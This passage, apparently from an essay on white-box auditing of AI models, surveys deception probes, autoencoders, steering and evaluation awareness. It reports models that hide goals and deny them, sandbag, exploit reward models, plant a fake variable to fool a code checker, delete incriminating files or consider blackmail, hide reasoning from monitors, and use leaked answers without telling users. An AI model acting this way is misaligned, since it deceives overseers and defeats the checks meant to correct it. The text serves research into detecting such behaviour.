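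A harmful side task leaves traces in an agent's actions, so a good enough reader could find it without examining the model's internal states. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore added a harder test, using eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so two models could give identical denials when one was lying and the other was telling the truth. This is very hard to arrange with people, since no two people differ only in what they are hiding. The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. An earlier study that used seven of the same models had found probes ineffective.

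This is strong evidence that activations can contain information about lies that is missing from the words, but weaker evidence that a probe is needed to get it. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method requires no access to activations, and its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of the most elaborate probe.

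One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only if the prompt identified them as business customers. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2 per cent when it described a customer on the free plan. The researchers suggest that in the second case the model may not represent itself as having the goal, so its denial is in a sense sincere. They reached a similar conclusion about the eighth model, which was meant to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe scored only 0.63 on that model's denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

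If that explanation is right, a lie-detecting probe can classify every statement correctly and still miss a dangerous aim, because the aim is dormant when the examiner asks about it. The probe also misses statements that are true but misleading, and it can't find a lie in a model that treats its own harmful behaviour as acceptable. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) examines this last limitation.

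Researchers disagree about whether a single probe can detect most kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and rejected a universal detector. Probes built for one type of deception scored 0.108 higher on average, and on one set of questions the AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. The study advises organisations to decide which threats they face and build a probe for each. That is sensible for a company worried about one kind of fraud, but it doesn't help much with deception that nobody has anticipated. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did well in settings far from their training data and were still improving at the largest amount of data tried, which suggests that a broad detector may be possible.

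### When deceptive conversations are rare

A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the thresholds that matter in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed 2 per cent false positives, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the cases. When it allowed 1 per cent, the probe caught only 18.9 per cent. (The deceptive agent here was Google's Gemini, whose activations outsiders cannot see. The researchers replayed its transcripts through a smaller open model and probed that instead, so they measured whether one model registers another's deception.)

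Even a much better probe would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Take one that catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is deceptive. The formula for the polygraph, pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), gives

0.00001 × 0.95 / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00095

so about one flagged conversation in 1,050 is deceptive. The false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 105,000 before a flag was more likely right than wrong.

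The Council had no better test to give the employees who failed a polygraph, but an AI developer can keep a flagged conversation, replay it exactly and apply further checks. The table shows what would happen to 10 million conversations if each further check were as accurate as the first and erred independently of the others.

| Checks that a conversation fails | Deceptive conversations (of 100) | Honest conversations (of 9,999,900) | Chance that it is deceptive |
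|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Two | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Three | 86 | 10 | 90% |

It is difficult to make a follow-up check independent of the first. Two probes trained on similar examples will probably misclassify the same honest conversations, in which case the second adds little. A useful follow-up has to examine the model in a different way.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes have another limitation, which is that somebody must think of the property before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns its own list of properties from a large collection of activations, without labels. It first converts an activation a into a much longer list of features, f:

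f = max(0, W₁a + c₁)

W₁ is a table of numbers and c₁ a list, both fixed by training. The maximum turns every negative result into zero, which switches that feature off. There may be many thousands of features, but training keeps all except a few of them at zero for any one activation. The autoencoder then uses the active features to build an approximation of the original activation, â:

â = W₂f + c₂

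Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activations, so the approximation is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features in f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

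At this stage the features have numbers instead of names. To label feature 4,071, a researcher collects the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share, or asks a language model to do so. If the passages are all recipes containing chocolate, "chocolate in recipes" is a reasonable label.

Each stage can introduce errors. The approximation is never exact, and a person reading the features cannot see what it leaves out. A concept that rarely appears in the training text may not get a feature. A label may fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly but not the rest, so a feature labeled "deception" might also respond to detective stories. Sparse autoencoders have disappointed many researchers, partly for these reasons.

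### Natural language autoencoders

A list of features is also a clumsy way to express something like "the user seems to be testing me". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use sentences instead. Their method needs two extra copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, the loss is the average of

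‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training favours those that led to the best reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Two copies of one model could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did degenerate into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries. They made these by showing passages to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asking it to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each one. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language.

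The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Training on summaries brought it to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8, so a good deal of each activation is still missing from its description.

To check the descriptions for a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

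### Checking the descriptions

A description can help rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied the company's own Claude models and tried to confirm several descriptions by other means.

In the most convincing case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to the descriptions, the model had inferred from very thin evidence that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the descriptions had led them to a fact that they could check and had not known.

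In another case, researchers had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions at that point referred to deception, which could be misread as evidence of a plan to deceive the user. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned a deception. The references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, and earlier descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool.

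The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured some, but not all, of what influenced the poem.

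The descriptions contain many invented details. For the couplet, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The researchers used a second model to check many such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to any single detail.

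Longer training did not make the verbalizer invent claims less often, even though deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The researchers take the unchanged rate as a sign that the reconstruction training probably does not cause the invention. They also point out that the verbalizer is a language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. A probe is a simple sum and is much less able to do this.

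All these checks for invention test claims about what was in the text, which anyone can look up. An auditor wants to know what the model was aiming at, which nobody can confirm by reading the text. The evidence does not show that themes are also more reliable than details in claims about the model's aims, though this seems reasonable to expect.

### Suspicions that the model does not write down

The most important use so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results can be falsely reassuring. Developers have mostly noticed evaluation awareness when a model wrote that it might be in a test.

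In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing suggesting that it doubted the story. But the natural language autoencoder's description of the model's internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

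Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such suspicions in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of them clearly referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote down a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives rates of 16 per cent in a test of whether Claude destroys files while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. In conversations with real users of Claude's website, the rate was below 1 per cent.

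Nobody can look up how the model actually interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they shifted the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted them the other way. When they rewrote test questions to sound like requests from real people, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

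This is good evidence that the measure tracks awareness, but the percentages themselves are unreliable. Checking 50 tokens and counting any single hit inflates false alarms. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware from errors alone. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the sentence where the model stated its suspicion, and even the descriptions of activations at neighbouring tokens gave no sign of it.

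The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The method could still serve as a second check on conversations flagged by a probe that uses little compute. Describing 50 tokens in each of the 100,094 flagged conversations in the example above would take about 2.5 billion tokens, which a large AI company could manage.

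### Finding a planted motive

The study also tested whether the method helps someone find a hidden motive from scratch, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with planted behaviours. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The invented study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

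The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use tools. It won if it discovered that the motive behind the target's odd habits was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score it. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

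This is a real advance, since the autoencoders had never been trained on the fake documents and the auditors read the motive from the activations. But an auditor who fails at least 85 per cent of the time can offer little reassurance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has such a motive. If an auditor who detects the motive 15 per cent of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing, that person should lower the estimate to about 46 per cent.

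The auditors also had help that a real investigation would lack. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, because earlier work on the same model had located the concept there. Autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network revealed particular habits but not the motive that explained them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and might have to train autoencoders on several.

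### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

For most of the past few years, the easiest way to learn what a model was doing was to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The chain of thought is in plain language, and reading it requires no white-box access. If it were complete and accurate, there would be less need for probes and autoencoders, but recent findings from the two leading developers suggest that it is becoming less reliable.

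OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

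These results mostly describe what Astra can do when told to hide. In other tests, OpenAI found it better behaved than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But a cleaner chain of thought could come from a model that has nothing to hide or from one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

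In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of recognising tests and reasoning about how it would be graded, which it did not always write down. The model also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability tools indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards and is open to all users. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the interpretability readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. According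 to system card results quoted in the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

If those readings are right, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in more than 40% of the audits meant to show how the model behaves. cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Reading the model's internal states may not be enough to find out. A more direct test is to suppress the awareness in the model's activations, run the same audit again and compare the model's behavior.

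## Pausing, editing and retraining a model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not be using it. In April 2026, Anthropic described a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway, then added an unused variable called No_macro_used to its script and set it to "True". Descriptions of the model's activations included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model had not written anything like that. This looks like an attempt to fool an automatic checker. But Anthropic did not test whether the hidden representation of a checker affected what the model did, so the model might have added the variable for some other reason.

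To find out whether a representation causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. Medical researchers run trials for the same reason. People who take vitamins may be healthier because vitamins help or only because healthy people are more likely to buy them, and giving vitamins to some people at random separates the two explanations. An experiment on a model can be better controlled than a medical trial, because researchers can run the same model on the same input twice and change only one thing between runs.

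### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a scenario that looks staged and a realistic version of it. Researchers run the model on the staged version and save its activations. They then run it on the realistic version, pause at a chosen layer and token, replace the activation there with the one saved from the staged run, and let the computation continue. If the model now responds as it did to the staged version, its behaviour depends on something in that activation.

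Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Researchers set an activation, or its component along one direction, to zero or to its average over many inputs, then see how the output changes.

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original activation, v is a direction and α sets the strength. If v points towards "this is a test", a positive α strengthens that representation and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers often find v by subtracting one average activation from another, as they do for a simple probe.

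Suppose a model has only two numbers at some layer, a₁ and a₂, and is deciding whether to delete incriminating files. Later layers compute

score = 3a₁ − 2

and the model refuses if the score is positive. They ignore a₂. The activations are (2, 5) for a staged scenario and (0, 1) for a realistic one.

| Run | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scenario, no edit | (2, 5) | 4 | Refuses |
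| Realistic scenario, no edit | (0, 1) | −2 | Deletes |
| Realistic, with a₁ patched in from the staged run | (2, 1) | 4 | Refuses |
| Realistic, with a₂ patched in from the staged run | (0, 5) | −2 | Deletes |
| Staged, with a₁ ablated to zero | (0, 5) | −2 | Deletes |
| Staged, steered with v = (1, 0) and α = −1 | (1, 5) | 1 | Refuses |

A probe that read only a₂ would separate the staged scenarios from the realistic ones perfectly, and by a wider margin than a probe that read a₁. But changing a₂ does not affect the decision, which depends entirely on a₁.

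The result also depends on the strength of the edit. Steering with α = −1 weakens the representation without changing the decision, while α = −2 changes the decision. With α = −20, a₁ would be −18, far from either of its normal values, so the model's response would reveal little about how it usually behaves.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of a test

Anthropic used steering in 2025 to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 14 directions that the researchers thought might represent this awareness. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers found the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, using pairs such as "The following is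 a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions at every token and repeated the tests.

The main test consisted of 100 staged temptations to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests much less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8 to 9 per cent, but for most directions it was between 1 and 5 per cent, or still zero.

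As a control, the researchers also steered along ten random features at the same strength. The model misbehaved in none of these runs, which numbered about 1,000 if they tried each feature on all 100 prompts. So steering at this strength doesn't cause misbehaviour just by disturbing the model.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant that had been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to uncover the leak, but a maintenance window gave the assistant a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused to delete it. When the researchers steered the model away from the idea of being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can influence the model even when its output doesn't mention it.

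The effect of suppression varied a lot between tests. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, which could be chance. On a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some directions clearly increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model go along with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

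Anthropic points out that a model may behave better when it recognises a test without plotting to deceive its testers. Recognising the test might remind it of its ethical principles. But a model that needs the reminder may behave worse without it, so the practical problem is the same.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions that represented awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For the controls, the researchers used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Deception increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved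 less than its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, did without it.

Suppression reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, includes another suppression experiment and summarises the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness as "only modest". In June, Anthropic described the effects in Sonnet 5 similarly, although that model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

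There is less evidence of this kind for newer models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports using white-box methods to read the model's internal states, but does not report suppressing any of them in that analysis. Some of the readings suggest that awareness can either improve or worsen behaviour. When the model represented its surroundings as fake, it sometimes behaved well and sometimes took an unauthorised action, perhaps because it expected no real harm. Suppressing awareness might worsen behaviour in the first kind of case and improve it in the second, so a small average effect could hide large changes in particular situations.

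### Why there is no comparable test for people

Suppose a bank suspects that a manager follows the rules only because she thinks the auditors are watching. The bank would like to remove her belief that they are watching, leave the rest of her mind as it was, and give her the same opportunity to steal.

The bank can hide its cameras or send an actor posing as a customer. This changes what the manager sees, but the bank can't check whether she has guessed the truth, and she has good reason not to say. A drink might make her less wary, but it would also affect her judgement, and the bank couldn't compare it with an equally strong drink that didn't affect her wariness. Psychologists can tell some volunteers they are being watched and leave others unobserved, but this measures the average effect on a group. The bank needs to know about this particular manager, and if it tests her under both conditions,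 she will remember the first test when she takes the second.

This is probably the clearest advantage that white-box access gives an examiner. It is separate from the advantage of testing identical copies repeatedly, for which black-box access is mostly enough.

### What an edit can miss or disturb

Steering is still a crude tool. Anthropic's researchers chose the strength for Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that left the model coherent, and had to use a lower strength in long conversations. They excluded transcripts in which the model produced nonsense. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it did so without writing out any reasoning about the deletion, which was unusual even for a misbehaving model. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have damaged its reasoning, or made it take every available action without thinking about the ethics.

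A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. If the "test" direction were partly an "ethics" direction, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour without showing anything about tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out.

The researchers therefore tested whether the same features also predicted behaviour when nobody edited them. They ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 staged temptations. In answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted good or bad conduct only slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that awareness of being tested plays some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation must have other causes.

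Good behaviour after suppression is also hard to interpret. It may not depend on recognising the test, or the edit may have left some of the model's awareness in place, for example in a direction that nobody tried. A drop in written suspicions doesn't rule out the second possibility, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it. Researchers can check the method on models whose real behaviour they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. If suppression made such a model behave during a test as it does in ordinary use, researchers would have more reason to trust the method on models whose behaviour is unknown.

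### Correcting mistakes by editing

Edits that are useful as experiments can still be poor at fixing a model. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct medical mistakes by editing activations. They gave two small language models 400 short cases, 144 of which doctors had classified as hazards, such as an overdose or an emergency in pregnancy. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 per cent) in its answers, yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 to get the gap of 53 percentage points that Konrad and colleagues cited.

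The subtraction mixes two measures, since AUROC is not the share of hazards that a probe catches, but this makes little difference. If the probe's scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 97 per cent of the hazards while flagging about 16 per cent of the harmless cases, the same share that the model's own answers flagged.

A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the model's answers against a list of keywords to decide whether it had recognised a hazard. When they refined the method, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9 per cent, roughly halving the gap.

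Part of the probe's success may also come from differences in writing style between the two sets of cases. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patient encounters. A probe that detected only which collection a case came from would flag 92 per cent of the hazards and 27 per cent of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of 0.83. The reported score is much higher, so the probe probably detected something about danger as well.

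The researchers then tried to use the internal information to correct the answers. The other model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that people can adjust directly. On Qwen, they tried sparse autoencoder features and two ways of shifting activations along the direction from the average for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. They called one of these activation patching, although it added a direction instead of swapping in an activation from another run. The table shows one main setting for each method.

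| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Patching" at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting the medical concepts did more harm than good, and adjusting random concepts had a similar effect. Steering at layer 23 worked best, but it still left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected five missed hazards but made the model miss five it had previously caught, no better than steering in a random direction. Steering that made the model flag hazards more often might also have produced more false alarms on harmless cases, which would matter in a clinic, but the comparison covers only the hazards.

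The complete failure of the autoencoder features is less informative than it looks, because a better autoencoder might have done more. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But they trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 activations from these same cases, and it switched on an average of 1,455 features per token, so it had hardly separated the activations into a few meaningful parts.

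The study tested two small models on one task, so it can't establish that editing fails in general. It does show that a direction that detects a problem very well can still be poor for correcting it. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person, and changing the model through training rather than editing.

Other evidence also favours training. Konrad and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and finetuning outperformed sparse autoencoders in tests of steering a model. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, which requires only black-box access. Finetuning means training it further on chosen examples, which uses gradients but doesn't require anyone to understand the result. So far, the methods that depend most on understanding a model's internals have not been the best at changing its behaviour.

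### How much control training gives

These results at least partly support Pope's side of his exchange with Soares. Developers can use gradients to change a system they don't understand, and parents and employers have nothing comparable.

The differences between Claude models suggest that training can change behaviour a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40 per cent of the research sabotage tests, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. Sonnet 4.5 recognised every scenario as a test, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. But when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose only to a few per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, or at least doesn't depend on the kinds of awareness they suppressed.

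Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the 100 staged temptations and Sonnet 4.5 in none, but the most effective edits raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to 8 or 9 per cent. Much of the improvement on that test may have depended on Sonnet 4.5 recognising that it was being tested.

The model's internal representations of tests, including the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", became more prominent during the later stages of training, although nobody at Anthropic had asked for this. Suppressing that feature increased misbehaviour, and Anthropic concluded that its growth was probably part of why the model misbehaved less in tests as training went on. Gradient descent acts according to a score, and a model can improve its score in ways that its developers never intended. This can happen even if Belrose is right that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick because it acts on everything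 in the network.

Pope was optimistic in 2023 partly because each of OpenAI's assistants had been more reliably aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. Since then, progress has been less even. Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor in most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but was somewhat easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than several recent Claude models to ignore explicit constraints or claim falsely to have finished a task, but it was also less honest under pressure. If its instructions told it to say that the moon landing was faked, for example, it would sometimes recognise the claim as false but go along with it because it judged the harm to be low.

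In another test, the answers to coding tasks had leaked into the files Mythos 5.1 was working with. The model used these answers without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. Anthropic has complete access to its models and strong reasons to make them honest, so this is some evidence that having access to a model's gradients doesn't let developers set every trait as they please.

With the same model, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The company could still retrain its models as thoroughly as before, but it was less sure what that training had produced.

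Pope also argued that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's rules, don't show that a model is uncontrollable, only that different people control it at different times. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about control, but it doesn't help a bank that wants a system to stay as its developer left it. A similar danger arises if the wrong person can edit the model.

### When training carries over to new situations

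A training method with a good record could substitute for inspection, as the sterilising process does for surgical instruments, but only if its effects carry over to situations not used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models.

One kind of training taught a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

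These results are encouraging for developers because they suggest that teaching general principles can change a model's behaviour in situations the training never covered. But a model that has absorbed a principle may get the same score as one that has learned to handle a particular kind of test, which makes it harder to judge a finished model by its scores. Telling the two kinds of training apart took separate audits, and a model that recognises those audits may behave better in them than it would elsewhere.

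Training and editing are therefore more useful together. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in both an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and the final one. Misbehaviour increased more in the earlier version, in some cases beyond the rate for Sonnet 4. If the later training had only taught the model to spot tests, the final version should have misbehaved as much as the earlier one under the same suppression. It misbehaved less, so the later training probably also improved the model's behaviour, whether or not it recognises a test.

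## Why complete access is not yet understanding

Developers can retrain a model without understanding it, but an auditor who wants to know the model's goals needs an explanation, which complete recordings don't automatically provide. Scientists and engineers have had the same trouble with much smaller systems that they could observe almost completely.

### A chip, a worm and a compiled program

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on something people already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in several early home computers, and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, which act as tiny switches. This let them record every switch at every moment while the chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and asked whether a neuroscientist with perfect data would discover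 how it works.

In one test, Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of a similar number made no difference. Some removals stopped only one game. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong performs some basic operation which that game needs and the others don't, but the chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but this revealed very little about how the chip produced a picture.

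Jonas and Kording's analyses found real structure in the chip, including its clock signal. But they did not reveal that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between a few small stores while doing arithmetic on them, which an engineering student could explain. The researchers had all the data, but their methods didn't supply the right concepts. This is a limited warning about complete recordings, because they ran only three programs and kept to standard methods. Interpretability researchers can test an explanation more strongly, by giving a model any input and swapping activations between runs.

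Another common example is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986, and 40 years later nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong most connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to.

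The chip is a better comparison for an AI model than the worm is. A model's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and no chemicals carry signals outside those connections. Anyone with the weights can find out what the model does with a given input by running it. But an auditor also wants to know what the model would do with inputs nobody has tried, and that requires either an explanation of how the model works or many more runs.

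Compiled software poses a similar problem. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and often comments, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that keep few of the names and none of the comments. Someone who has only the compiled program can read every byte of it, pause it, change its memory and run it again, which is most of what white-box access provides for a model. Specialists can work out what such a program does, but a small piece of malicious software may take them weeks. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than most programs, and nobody wrote source code for what the model learned, so there may be no tidy original to recover.

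People can miss a deliberately hidden flaw even when they have the source code. In early 2024 an attacker put a back door into XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Anyone could download and inspect the files. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door in March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He knew where to look because of the delay, and he could then use the files to establish what was wrong.

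Defenders of the white-box argument have a good reply to the comparison with compiled programs, which is that people can differentiate a neural network. Changing one bit of a program may do nothing or may crash it. A network's output usually changes smoothly as its weights and activations change, so one backward sweep shows how strongly each number influenced an answer. This makes training possible, and it helps researchers narrow a search. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes near one input. Suppose part of a model computes

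h = max(0, t − 9)

where t is the number of words in the prompt that belong to a ten-word password, and the model misbehaves whenever h is above zero. With fewer than nine of the words present, h is zero and so is its slope, so the gradient gives no hint that the password exists. A person who could read the formula would see the danger at once. In a real network, the formula is spread over many weights that nobody has labelled.

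### What gets in the way of an explanation

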